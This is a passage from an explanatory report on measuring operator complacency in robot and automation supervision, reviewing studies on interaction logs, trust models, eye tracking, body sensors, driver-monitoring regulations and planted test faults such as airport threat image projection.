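None of this would give a warning of complacency during a shift. Scores on the original scale hardly change in three months. That makes the scale a respectable measure of disposition, but a score this stable cannot show that an operator who was checking properly at nine o'clock had stopped by eleven.

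Questions about how the operator feels at the moment might do better. In the 24-person experiment, participants who reported feeling more energetic detected more failures of constant automation, but only at first. To follow changes in how the operator feels, a company would have to keep asking, and every questionnaire would distract the operator from the robots. The questions might also change the behaviour they were supposed to measure, as may have happened in Bagheri and Jamieson's experiment. That could be useful as a reminder to check the robots, but the answers would no longer show how the operator monitors when nobody asks.

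## Interaction logs as a measure of monitoring

Unlike a questionnaire, an interaction log can record an operator's actions through a whole shift without interrupting the work. However, complacency consists mostly of omissions, such as missed checks, which a log doesn't record. To identify missed checks, an analyst must first know which checks the work required.

### Counting the checks behind a decision

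Bahner, Hüper and Manzey worked out the required checks in advance for *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), which comes closer than most studies to measuring complacency directly. Twenty-four people supervised a simulated process control system. When something broke, a software aid diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. Participants could verify the diagnosis by calling up readings from the system, and the researchers recorded which ones they opened. They compared these with the readings a person would need to confirm that diagnosis:

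share of needed checks made = needed readings opened / all needed readings.

Someone who opened two of four needed readings would score 50 percent, however many irrelevant readings they also opened. This standard is simpler than a calculated checking interval because it covers only what to look at once the aid has made a diagnosis, not how often to look at a quiet system.

Participants generally checked less than they needed to, and they checked especially little when they followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Because the researchers measured checking separately from errors, they could show this link, which detection rates alone can't establish.

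The experiment also exposed some participants to deliberate failures of the aid during training, while the others only learned that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked more afterwards, although the researchers cautioned that such training might not remove the risk. The experiment was too small to settle that point. With 12 people in each group, if nobody in one group followed the wrong diagnosis, at least five people in the other would have to follow it for the difference to be statistically significant.

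In two later experiments, reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that some participants opened every reading they needed and still followed the aid's wrong advice, although the readings contradicted it. The researchers suggested that people may discount evidence against the aid, or look at it without taking it in. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the operator verified the advice, though a low score still shows that the operator could not have fully verified it from the readings.

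A robot company could apply the same measure to requests that need a decision. Before approving a crossing, an operator might need to open the left camera, the right camera and the signal status. Opening only one of the three would give a score of 33 percent. This works only if operators have to open each view, because they can check a camera feed that is always on screen without leaving a trace in the log. Hiding the feeds until someone clicks on them would improve the log, but the operator would be less likely to notice a problem by chance.

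### Suspicious entries with innocent explanations

Most logs don't come with a list of required checks, so analysts have to rely on whatever the software records. A careful operator can also produce each of the patterns that look like complacency.

| What the log holds | Pattern that looks complacent | How a careful operator could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | A slow response to a stuck robot | Giving the robot time to free itself |
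| Interventions | Hardly any in a shift | Supervising robots that needed no help |
| Screens opened | Very few | Using a main screen that already shows enough |
| Alarms acknowledged | Many within a few seconds | Having found the one fault that set them all off |
| Recommendations accepted | Nearly all | Checking recommendations that were nearly all right |

Very quick responses are just as ambiguous. An operator who approves a robot's crossing within a second may not have looked, or may have been watching the robot before the request arrived.

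An experiment in process control shows how much these entries depend on the equipment. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. Each participant dealt with three faults, from a simple pressure problem to an overheating reactor that set off a flood of alarms. The researchers analysed data from 87 participants in four groups. The first group had a basic alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI assistant.

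During the reactor fault, the group with filtered alarms acknowledged more alarms than the basic group and made fewer errors. The group with on-screen procedures acknowledged fewer, and the group with the AI assistant acknowledged more, but neither change came with a reliable difference in errors. A supervisor who used acknowledgements to judge operators' attention would partly be measuring the effect of their interfaces.

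Alarm acknowledgements could mislead in a different way during the pressure fault. People with the AI assistant acknowledged fewer alarms than people who had only the filter and on-screen procedures. They also reacted sooner and recovered the plant faster, so they had fewer alarms to acknowledge.

Amazu and colleagues made almost 100 comparisons of this kind, so about five would look significant by chance even if the equipment made no difference. This makes the individual results less certain than the general point. The log was also incomplete, because the software counted the procedures that people opened on screen but not what the first two groups read on paper. A robot system's log would have the same gap if an operator looked up a fault in a printed manual or asked a colleague.

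More logged activity doesn't necessarily mean better monitoring. The researchers suggest that someone who acknowledges many alarms or opens many procedures may have failed to identify the one that matters. An analyst who scored operators by their number of clicks might therefore rate a confused operator as highly attentive.

### Skilled operators who step in late

The tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which novices stepped in first, is the clearest example of an ambiguous delay from robot supervision. Participants watched recordings of the simulated robot, so they all saw the same events until they stepped in. One intermediate participant said they had waited 10 to 20 seconds after the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes solved such problems within that time.

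To see whether the interventions helped, the researchers ran the simulation forward from the waypoint each participant had chosen. The robot generally explored more of the tunnels after help from intermediate and experienced participants than after help from novices, which didn't reliably improve on leaving the robot alone. The experienced participants tended to point the robot away from where it had failed, while the others often chose a poor direction and caused detours.

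In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until late in the run, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Few participants noticed and corrected that mistake. Most interventions in this tunnel therefore achieved little or did harm, although in a log they would look like signs of an alert operator.

These results suggest that a log is more informative when it connects the time of an intervention with what the robot did next. They don't show how to tell patience from neglect, because participants had nothing to do except watch one robot, so few were likely to be late through neglect. Participants could step in only once per tunnel, and doing so ended the run, which might have encouraged impatient people to step in early. The researchers also assigned expertise levels afterwards from participants' self-reports,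 and the experienced group was very small.

Confidence ratings would not have identified the skilled participants. On average, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants at 6.8, and intermediate participants at 4.2. Only 19 people gave ratings, but the novices' high confidence did not reflect better results.

### Predicting errors in the chemical plant

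Amazu and colleagues also used two kinds of model to try to predict from the logs which runs would end in an error. They wanted to avoid eye trackers and brain sensors, which operators may find intrusive, and to use data that a plant's control system could already store.

Logistic regression gives each measure a weight, adds the weighted measures together and converts the sum into a probability:

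p(error) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)).

Here the x's are measures such as the number of displays opened, and the b's are weights the researchers estimate from past runs. The second model, a Bayesian network, sorts each measure into ranges and estimates how often each range occurs in runs with and without an error. It also allows some measures to depend on each other, so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice.

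The Bayesian network classified 89.5 percent of runs correctly. It identified 78 percent of the errors, and 84 percent of the runs it flagged contained one. Logistic regression classified about 86 percent of runs correctly. The number of alarms and the kind of fault were the best predictors in both models. The number of displays opened and the response time helped less. Reaction time, meaning how long someone took to switch the relevant control to manual, did not help in either model, although it might seem the most obvious sign of inattention.

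Most of this accuracy came from knowing which fault the person faced. Almost nobody failed on the pressure fault, while about 65 percent failed on the reactor fault, according to the network's own estimates. Someone who ignored the operator's behaviour and predicted an error in every reactor run, and in no others, would have done roughly as follows:

| Measure | Guess from the fault alone | Bayesian network |
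|---|---|---|
| Runs judged correctly | 82% | 89.5% |
| Errors identified | 78% | 78% |
| Flagged runs that contained an error | 65% | 84% |

The network found no larger share of errors than the simple guess, but it wrongly flagged fewer people. That would be useful in a control room, though it is much less impressive than 89.5 percent sounds.

Even this advantage may be partly circular. The researchers counted alarms over the whole run, including those that went off because the operator was already failing. In the reactor fault, they defined an error as reaching the highest temperature alarm, which would be among the alarms counted. They defined "response time" for that fault as the time of the participant's last action before the temperature jumped. Both measures therefore partly record the outcome, but a company that wanted a warning could use only what was logged before the error. The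 article also describes the network's inputs inconsistently, and some of its lists include measures of the participant's performance.

Response time also meant different things for different faults. For the reactor fault, a longer time meant that the participant had kept the plant stable for longer. This helps explain an odd result in the logistic regression, where longer response times went with fewer errors. If a company merged several kinds of robot trouble into one "response time" column, a long time could easily indicate good performance in some rows and poor performance in others.

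The researchers validated the network by splitting the runs at random 1,000 times, each time fitting it to one part and testing it on the other, which held about 82 runs. Repeating the process makes the result less dependent on any one split. But each participant contributed runs on several faults, and the article doesn't say whether one person's runs always stayed in the same part. If they didn't, the network was partly tested on people whose other runs had been used to fit it. The effect on the measured accuracy may be small, because each person met each fault only once, but the accuracy for a new operator is still uncertain.

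The model was trained to predict whether a person handled an alarm correctly, not whether they were complacent. Someone could ignore the plant until the alarm sounded and still fix the fault perfectly, or pay attention throughout and fail because the reactor problem was too hard. Participants were also newcomers in a short experiment, so they had little time to become complacent.

### Inferring trust from answers

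Other researchers have tried to infer the operator's state of mind from the log instead of predicting errors. They assume that a state such as high trust cannot be observed directly but changes how the operator behaves. A hidden-state model uses the logged behaviour to calculate how likely each state is.

Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built such a model to decide how much information a robot should show its user. Online participants searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search, a scout robot recommended light or heavy armour, and the participant accepted or rejected the advice. Searching in light armour took three seconds, but meeting gunmen added another 20. Heavy armour was always safe and took seven seconds. The robot was right 70 percent of the time. Depending on the mission, it showed its recommendation alone,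 with a danger reading, or with a danger reading and seven thermal images.

The model has two levels of trust and two levels of workload, and it works in steps:

1. It starts with an 87 percent probability that the person's trust is high.
2. It adjusts this probability according to the robot's new recommendation, the amount of information shown and whether the previous recommendation was right.
3. It updates the probability when the person answers. A person with high trust agrees 97.9 percent of the time, and a person with low trust disagrees 99.7 percent of the time.
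4. It updates workload separately from response time. Answers within about 1.2 seconds point to low workload and slower ones to high workload.

Leaving out the second step for simplicity, suppose that a person disagrees with the first recommendation. The new probability of high trust is

(0.871 × 0.0213) / (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.9971) ≈ 0.13.

One disagreement lowers the probability from 87 to 13 percent, while one agreement would raise it to almost 100 percent. The model's measure of trust therefore reflects little more than the person's latest answer.

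An operator's answer alone can't show whether they checked the recommendation. This robot is right 70 percent of the time, so a perfect checker would agree with it that often, and the model would usually assign that person high trust. Someone who always agreed without checking would get the same label a little more often. If the robot were right 99 percent of the time, the perfect checker would agree with 99 recommendations in 100 and the complacent person with all 100. An analyst could tell them apart only by their answers to the one wrong recommendation, and would have to know that it was wrong.

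Agreement can also follow from the costs, without any change in trust. If the robot reports no gunmen, there is still a 30 percent chance that some are present. Without further information, light armour would then cost an average of

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds,

compared with seven for heavy armour. The best policy is therefore to wear heavy armour every time. A person who followed it would accept all the robot's recommendations of heavy armour and reject all the others, and the model would show trust swinging up and down while the person applied one sensible rule throughout. Akash and colleagues describe the frequent agreement with heavy armour as over-trust, though they also recognise that participants were being cautious. Participants didn't know the robot's failure rate, so they couldn't have done this calculation exactly, but anyone who simply wanted to avoid the 20-second penalty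 would have behaved in the same way.

The workload half of the model is similarly ambiguous. A designer who wanted to spare users effort would welcome an answer within a second as a sign of low workload, but the same answer might alarm a supervisor worried about complacency.

Before fitting the model, the researchers removed 25 of the 221 participants because each had at least one response longer than about 40 seconds, which suggested that they weren't engaged. Removing them makes sense for a model of how people weigh a robot's advice, but it excludes some of the people a company would most want to detect.

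The researchers fitted the model to answers and response times, assuming, based on earlier studies, that these reflect trust and workload. They compared control policies based on the model with an aid that didn't adapt, and reported that adapting the information could improve the team's performance. This is good evidence that the model can help choose what to display, but not that its hidden state is trust, because a policy that responded to people's latest answers could help them whatever those answers reflected. The researchers also assumed that one model fits everybody, so the experiment can't show how well it describes any particular operator.

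A later model comes closer to the conditions in which complacency usually appears, because its participants had a second task. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), Mangalindan and Srivastava had people track targets while supervising a mobile robot that collected objects. The robot could collect an object by itself or ask for help, and the supervisor could rely on it or interrupt it.

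In this model, trust and engagement vary continuously. The model calculates each new value from the previous one and what has just happened, including how the robot acted and whether it succeeded. It then uses both values and the difficulty of the next object to estimate the probability that the supervisor will leave the robot alone. According to the model, people were more likely to interrupt during difficult collections when their trust and engagement were low.

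The researchers used these estimates to decide when the robot should ask for help, and most participants performed better than under a simpler policy. The test again measured performance, and a better team score doesn't show whether a supervisor who left the robot alone was neglecting it or had correctly judged that it would succeed.

### Comparing the operator's choice with the better one

Okamura and Yamada avoided part of this problem by including the automation's actual reliability in their method. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. They could leave each inspection to the drone's software or do it themselves. The software became less reliable in some weather.

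The method compares two probabilities, the chance that the software will get the inspection right and the chance that the person will. If the person chooses the software, they presumably believe that it will do better than they would. If it is actually worse, then

believed reliability of the software > reliability of the person > actual reliability of the software.

The method flags over-trust when a person's choices imply that they overestimate the software, and under-trust when they insist on working by hand although the software would do better. In the experiment, a flag triggered a cue to the participant, and simple cues helped over-trusting participants choose more appropriately.

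This rule comes closer to testing complacency than agreement alone does, because it doesn't penalise people for relying on good automation. But it accounts only for accuracy. Suppose an operator is right 90 percent of the time and takes a minute per inspection, while the software is right 85 percent of the time and takes five seconds. An operator with a long queue might reasonably choose the software without overestimating its accuracy. The rule is also based on the choice to use automation, so it could flag someone who uses the software and then carefully checks every result.

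The bigger obstacle outside a simulator is that a company would need to know both probabilities at the time. If it knew that a robot was currently worse than a person at judging a crossing, it should probably make the robot stop and hand over control. The rule would be more useful for known weaknesses. For example, if past records showed that the robots often misjudge traffic lights in low sun, the company could look for operators who keep approving crossings in low sun without opening a camera.

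In the experiment, the researchers controlled the software's reliability and could check the flags against it. They did not separately measure how closely participants were watching, so the results support using the rule to detect poor choices rather than poor monitoring.

### What the models learn to predict

To build a model that detects complacency, researchers need examples labeled with the answer the model should learn to give. The choice of label matters more than the choice of algorithm. A model trained on errors will partly learn which situations are difficult, as the chemical-plant model did. A model trained on questionnaire ratings will learn about operators' attitudes, which may not match how often they check. A model trained on supervisors' judgments of who is complacent will learn the supervisors' assumptions, and might flag patient experts because their supervisors dislike slow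 responses.

The share of needed checks that an operator makes is a better label because it describes the monitoring itself. But a company that can calculate this share doesn't need a model to detect skipped checks, because the log already records them. A model would be useful only for forecasting, such as predicting skipped checks in the third hour of a shift from the operator's behaviour in the first two. Any test of such a model should compare it with the simple forecast that the operator will check as much today as last week.

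No published study appears to have used interaction logs to predict complacency in individual operators and tested the predictions on data not used to build the model. Existing studies predict errors, workload, trust or reliance instead. Some of these may be related to complacency, but nobody has shown what share of warnings based on them would correctly identify it, and that share would also depend on how common complacency is.

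A model fitted to one operator may do better than a model fitted to everyone. Amazu and colleagues describe a study by Braarud and colleagues that used speech, alarms and interface activity to classify workload in a setting close to a real control room. The best models were right 61 percent of the time on data from whole crews, and 72 percent on average when trained for a single operator. The gain is plausible because people differ in how much they click and talk when nothing is wrong.

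A personal model needs weeks of data before a company can use it to assess a new employee, and if the employee was already complacent during those weeks, complacent behavior would become the baseline. The model would also need fresh data whenever the company changed the display, the alarm settings or the robots' software, since any of these could change how much a careful operator clicks.

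## Gaze, camera and body-sensor monitoring

An interaction log misses every check an operator makes without touching the controls. Cameras and body sensors can record some of these checks, and can also detect signs of sleepiness that a log misses. Much of the evidence comes from driving, because new cars in the EU must now have a system that monitors where the driver looks. Some also comes from railways and aviation.

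### From a face to a warning

In the driving simulator described in *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025), an infrared camera behind the steering wheel took 60 images a second. From each image, software estimated the direction of the driver's face, how many millimetres the eyes were open, and the horizontal and vertical angles of the gaze. To produce a warning from these measurements, a monitor also needs a map that assigns each gaze angle to a region, such as the windscreen or the centre console. The monitor times how long the driver looks away from where they should be looking and sounds an alert when that time passes a limit.

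The limit can apply to one long look or to several short ones added together. A review for the European Commission cites a threshold of two seconds in total looking away from the road within any six-second window. A driver who alternates between looking down for one second and up for one second would break that limit, but not a three-second limit on a single look.

Head direction alone is not enough to tell where someone is looking, because people can look down at a phone without moving their heads. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, calls this "lizard" movement and calls turning the whole head "owl" movement. Its *DSM Dossier Guidance* (2022) lists them as separate test cases.

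Mapping where a robot operator should look is harder than mapping where a driver should look. A driver should mostly be watching the road, but a robot operator may have good reason to look at any of a dozen camera feeds. Small errors in the gaze estimate also matter more. If the operator sits 70 centimetres from the screen, a two-degree error moves the estimated point by about 2.4 centimetres. On a crowded screen, the software could then assign the look to the wrong robot.

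### What new cars have to detect

The EU has required distraction warnings in new vehicle types since July 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, according to the Norwegian site Europalov. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that in March 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation based on the same rule.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require the system to warn drivers who look down for too long. Looking down roughly means looking at anything more than 30 degrees below eye level, except the windows and a margin around them. The warning must come within 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometres per hour or more, and within six seconds at speeds from 20 up to 50. Manufacturers may allow another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. The system doesn't have to respond to a long look out of a side window. It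 also doesn't have to detect cognitive distraction, in which the driver's eyes are on the road but their mind is elsewhere, although manufacturers may add warnings for it.

A warning at the 3.5-second limit would probably have come too late during the operator's last look down before the Tempe crash. That look began six seconds before impact, so the warning could have come as late as 2.5 seconds before impact. To stop in time, she needed to be braking fully by the two-second mark, and few people could look up, understand the scene and brake in half a second. But the same system would have warned her about 23 minutes earlier, during a look that lasted 26.5 seconds, and probably on other occasions. Those earlier warnings might have made more difference than the last one.

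The official test of these systems is fairly easy to pass. It needs only one driver, who by default wears no glasses or hat and has no beard. The driver stares at up to 14 points, such as a knee, the gear lever and the infotainment screen, at two speeds. If no warning comes, the testers can repeat that check twice, and the system fails only if it misses all three times. Suppose that a system randomly missed one long downward look in five. Its chance of passing all 28 checks would be

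(1 − 0.2³)²⁸ ≈ 0.80.

Real misses are probably not random, because a camera that can't capture the eyes at a certain angle will keep missing them. The test is therefore better at finding fixed blind spots than at measuring reliability. Manufacturers must also submit results from repeated tests with a representative range of drivers and keep false alarms to a minimum, but the annexes set no maximum false-alarm rate. So a pass doesn't show what share of distracted moments a system detects or what share of its warnings are right.

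Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) limits one long look off the road to three to four seconds and also adds up repeated short looks. Euro NCAP's testers drive each car on the road and may withhold points if the monitoring would seriously annoy drivers. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* treats phone use as a form of short distraction. A car needs continuous eye and head tracking to earn five stars, according to *Euro NCAP*, a summary by the road-safety group ETSC.

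The annex to a separate EU rule on drowsiness, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341*, requires a warning when a driver's drowsiness reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a self-rating from 1 to 9. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* explains that many such warning systems infer drowsiness mainly from steering. The first one in a production car used changes in lane position. Neither signal is available from a robot operator who isn't steering anything.

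### Where people look when they watch two robots

The eye-tracking experiment by Zhou and colleagues is closer to a robot operator's work. They developed Attune, a tool designers could use before a fleet goes into service to learn what attracts a particular operator's attention. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots working in a kitchen or living room, or searching along a hallway. Each robot had three cameras, one on the ceiling, one on its head and one on its gripper.

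Attune counted a gaze shift when a participant looked at one view and then another, each for at least a tenth of a second. Afterwards, participants replayed some of their shifts and explained why they had switched from one view to the other. A language model grouped the explanations into patterns, which the participants could correct.

To compare participants, the researchers calculated an attraction score for each robot activity:

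attraction score = share of shifts to the other robot during the activity / share of time the activity took.

If a robot spent 10 percent of the time using its gripper but received 20 percent of its shifts while doing so, the score would be 2. Precise gripper movements scored above 1. Driving around and standing idle scored below 1, and one participant reported being bored while a robot was stuck. This is worrying for delivery robots, because a robot that has stopped is often the one that needs help. But participants had no failures to catch, so they had no particular reason to watch an idle robot.

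People differed considerably in what attracted their attention. The published agreement figures imply that two participants' rankings of the robots' actions correlated at only about 0.17 on average. Among people who watched the same kind of scene, the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.6. For the robots' basic movements, such as extending an arm, the correlation across the whole group was close to zero. Where people look therefore depends a good deal on the scene, so a company that compared an operator with colleagues who had watched different robots could mistake a difference in robots for a difference in attention.

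Zhou and colleagues warn against treating the remaining differences as stable traits. Each participant attended only one session and saw a different pair of videos. All of them had to talk to the robots aloud, which some did constantly and others only when something seemed wrong.

The explanations show why gaze data alone can't establish why someone looked at something. One participant switched robots because "I just wanted to check how Robot 2 was doing", and another because a large object appeared on screen. The first sounds like deliberate monitoring and the second like a reaction to something eye-catching, but the data would show both as a jump from one view to another. Some participants also discovered that they stopped paying attention when a scene became predictable, which is close to complacency. Such discoveries make a replay useful for training but less reliable as evidence. One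 participant could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had made them "fake remember".

### Train drivers in a simulator and on a closed line

Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, tested whether body sensors could detect fatigue in professional train drivers. Fourteen drove in a simulator and six others drove a real train in Saxony, on a line closed to other traffic. In each session, the drivers drove for 15 minutes, spent an hour on a tiring memory task in which they heard numbers and had to recall earlier ones, and then drove for another 15 minutes.

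The researchers recorded drivers' blinks, heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and brain activity, the last with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). They also measured how quickly drivers sounded the horn on seeing an orange target beside the track. In the simulator, they counted missed responses on the dead man's handle, a control that drivers must keep operating to show they are awake.

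| Measure | Simulator, first drive | Simulator, second drive | Real line, first drive | Real line, second drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness (1 to 9) | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Heart rate variability (standardised) | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| Breathing rate (standardised) | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Seconds to respond to a target | 4.5 | 3.7 | 11.7 | 3.5 |

Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to rise when the body is relaxed. It rose in both settings, and breathing slowed, as the researchers had predicted for tired drivers. Brain activity, blinks and skin conductance did not change as predicted.

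None of the statistical tests comparing the two drives was significant, and the real-line sample was too small for any to be. Heart data there came from five drivers, and with five people the test used can't give a p-value below 0.0625, even if everyone changes in the same direction. With six people the minimum is about 0.03, which is still too high after correcting for several tests. The simulator sample was big enough to detect a large, consistent change, but none was found, so the agreement between the two settings is encouraging but weak evidence.

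The heart and breathing results might reflect drivers calming down as they got used to the sensors and the situation, rather than fatigue. The study didn't test this with a comparison group that rested for an hour between drives.

Outside the simulator, vibration broke cable connections and several sensors overloaded the wireless link. Only three of the six drivers provided usable blink data and target response times. The drivers' job also changed on the real line, where they had to control the train's speed themselves instead of having the simulator regulate it. The results therefore don't show how the sensors would work during long periods of supervision in ordinary service.

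The drivers felt sleepier on the second drive, but they responded faster to the targets and missed about as many responses on the dead man's handle as before. Bosch and colleagues concluded that behaviour alone is not enough to judge alertness, because a practised response can continue while alertness falls. Earlier research on dead man's pedals had found the same weakness. A robot company that asked operators to press a button every few minutes would probably have the same problem.

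This experiment doesn't show that the behavioural measures missed a real decline, though, because the researchers had no evidence that drivers had become worse at noticing problems. They consider practice with the targets the most likely reason for the faster responses. The sleepier drivers may also have been driving well, since average sleepiness stayed far below the level at which the EU requires a warning.

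### Looking for disengagement in the eyes and brain

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve people supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. They had to notice changes in altitude, speed, heading or flaps and judge whether each change followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. The researchers assumed that longer waits would make people disengage and that a longer session would lower their vigilance.

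After longer waits, people responded more slowly to the change, and in the seconds before it they moved their eyes less and rested them longer on each spot. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their eyes seemed to narrow, though that result was uncertain. If the two patterns hold up, a monitor might be able to distinguish an operator who has drifted away from the task from one whose vigilance is falling.

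The effects were small and of little use for prediction. The researchers trained a separate model for each person to predict from eye movements whether the next response would be fast or slow. The best accuracy was 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If 5 percent of an operator's responses were slow and the model was equally accurate for slow and fast ones, about 6 percent of its warnings of a slow response would be correct.

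Even that figure comes from favourable conditions. The researchers left out responses close to the person's median time, which are the hardest to classify. They also removed changes that got no response, which would be the most important cases for a company worried about complacency. They put these at about 10 percent of the total, though their counts suggest nearer 16 percent.

Studies of brain activity report higher accuracy. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* used EEG to measure vigilance in 13 people in a laboratory and ten professional air traffic controllers in a realistic setting, and reports up to 84 percent accuracy for the controllers. But brain signals differ between individuals, so a model trained and tested on the same people can be less accurate on anyone else. A company hiring a new controller would need to know how the model performs on people whose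 data wasn't used to train it.

Ficarella and colleagues got their 56 percent by testing each model on other responses from the same person in the same session. *Tracing Pilots' Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling* also calibrated its EEG model separately for each participant, using the person's responses to a series of tones. Neither design can show how much accuracy would fall with a new operator. The control-room workload study by Braarud and colleagues suggests that the loss could be substantial, since its models did noticeably better when trained for one operator than when trained on whole crews.

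The studies closest to robot supervision are very small. *Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model* used EEG to look for low vigilance in five people on a flight simulator, and *A BCI Based Alerting System for Attention Recovery of UAV Operators* tested an inattention detector on four. Even if a method worked for all five people in such a study, it could plausibly fail for about half of other operators.

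A change of setting can also reduce accuracy. Somon, Giebeler and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness*, point out that a standard laboratory task can't reproduce the complexity of real work and that bulky equipment restricts movement. Drowsiness has several causes, and *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) warns that a system trained on one dataset may not recognise drowsiness from another cause. The memory task in the train study, for example, tired people through effort, whereas a supervisor of reliable robots is more likely to tire from having too little to do.

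### Awake, facing the screen and not checking

A camera can show that an operator's eyes are closed or turned away from every screen, which is much more direct evidence of inattention than the steering-wheel torque in the Mountain View crash. Body sensors may eventually indicate sleepiness fairly well. But both can miss complacency, because a complacent operator can be rested, comfortable and facing the right screen.

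Eye tracking may not distinguish an attentive operator from a complacent one. Two operators could both look at a robot's green status tile once a minute, with identical eye movements. One remembers where the robot was at the last look and notices that it hasn't moved, while the other sees only that the tile is green. Heart rate wouldn't distinguish them either, because an operator with good reason to be relaxed may have the same heart rate as one who has stopped thinking about the robots.

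Operators' minds may also wander to things unrelated to their task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviewed research on mind wandering and on the difficulty of taking over from automation. In 2018 the same researchers reported that mind wandering was independent of how reliable the automation was. If that is right, even a sensor that detected mind wandering perfectly would not detect complacency, which depends on relying on the machine.

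Gaze data are most useful when a decision requires particular checks. An eye tracker could extend Bahner and colleagues' measure, the share of needed checks made, to camera feeds that are always on screen. Even a full score wouldn't prove that the operator had verified anything, since people can look straight at a failure without noticing it. The minimum length of a look also matters, because the tenth of a second used in Attune is hardly long enough to judge whether a junction is clear.

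### Calibration to one person and drift between days

People differ in how often they blink and how their hearts beat, so body-sensor readings usually need to be compared with the operator's own normal values. Bosch and colleagues, for example, standardised heart and breathing measurements against each driver's own values. A company that wanted a warning during a shift would need comparison values recorded earlier, and each obvious choice of when to record them has a problem.

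If the system takes its baseline at the start of each shift, the baseline for an operator who arrives exhausted will reflect that exhaustion. Euro NCAP's definition of impairment includes impairment present from the start of a journey as well as impairment that builds up during it. A baseline from the previous week avoids the problem, but a cold, a strong coffee or a slightly different sensor position could then look like a change in alertness.

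An invented example shows how much ordinary variation can matter. Suppose an alert operator averages 15 blinks a minute, with a standard deviation of 4 between days, and tiredness adds 3 blinks a minute. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of alert days, the company would have to set the threshold at about 21.6 blinks a minute, which would detect only about 19 percent of tired days. Averaging over a longer period within one day wouldn't help, because the variation is between days.

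The train drivers and the autopilot supervisors each took part in one session, so neither experiment can show how stable the signals are from day to day. The four participants in the drone study repeated their flights over two days, which is still much too short to establish what is normal for someone who does the job all year. As with a personal model based on logs, a company would need weeks of data and independent evidence of how well the operator was monitoring each day.

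## Planted faults and the number needed to judge one operator

A company can test whether an operator notices failing robots by planting a fault, which is an artificial failure with a known correct response. For example, the software might show a robot standing in the middle of a crossing while its status tile stays green. The fault counts as detected if the operator reports the robot within two minutes, and as missed otherwise.

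A planted fault tests monitoring more directly than gaze or clicks do, because the company knows what the operator should have done and when. It also knows how many faults there were, which it rarely does with real ones. A miss doesn't show whether the operator was complacent or just busy, but someone who often misses realistic planted faults will probably miss real ones too.

The idea of planting faults is older than most of the automation in this field. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

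### Fake weapons in airport X-ray images

Airport security has the most experience with planted faults, through a system called threat image projection (TIP). Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works for hand luggage:

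1. The software picks an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item from a library. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each library held about 1,000 images.
2. It projects the image at a random position into the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. At this airport it did so for 2.9 percent of bags.
3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button. The system records a hit if the screener presses it in time, and otherwise a miss.
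4. The system immediately tells the screener whether the item was a fake.
5. After a hit, the fake disappears and the screener examines the real bag again.

Screeners of hold baggage often work away from the passengers and their luggage, so the software can show them images of entire fake bags. Some of these bags are harmless, which lets the airport count false alarms as well as misses.

The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. The scores therefore need to be reliable, meaning that they should differ because the screeners differ and not because of luck. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variation in scores comes from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues cite minimums of 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 for decisions that affect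 an individual.

Hofer and Schwaninger checked reliability by comparing each screener's hit rates on odd and even days. For 333 screeners of hand luggage, the two rates correlated at only 0.19 over one month and 0.33 over seven months. Almost everyone in this group found almost all the fakes, so there was little real difference between screeners to measure. For 74 screeners of hold baggage, who had a harder set of images, the correlation was 0.70 over one month and 0.94 over 16 months.

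The hold screeners' hit rates in the first eight months correlated at only 0.75 with their hit rates in the next eight. Both comparisons over 16 months used about eight months of data on each side, so the drop from 0.94 to 0.75 suggests that screeners' abilities changed relative to one another over time. A score that is very reliable for the period it covers can therefore become outdated.

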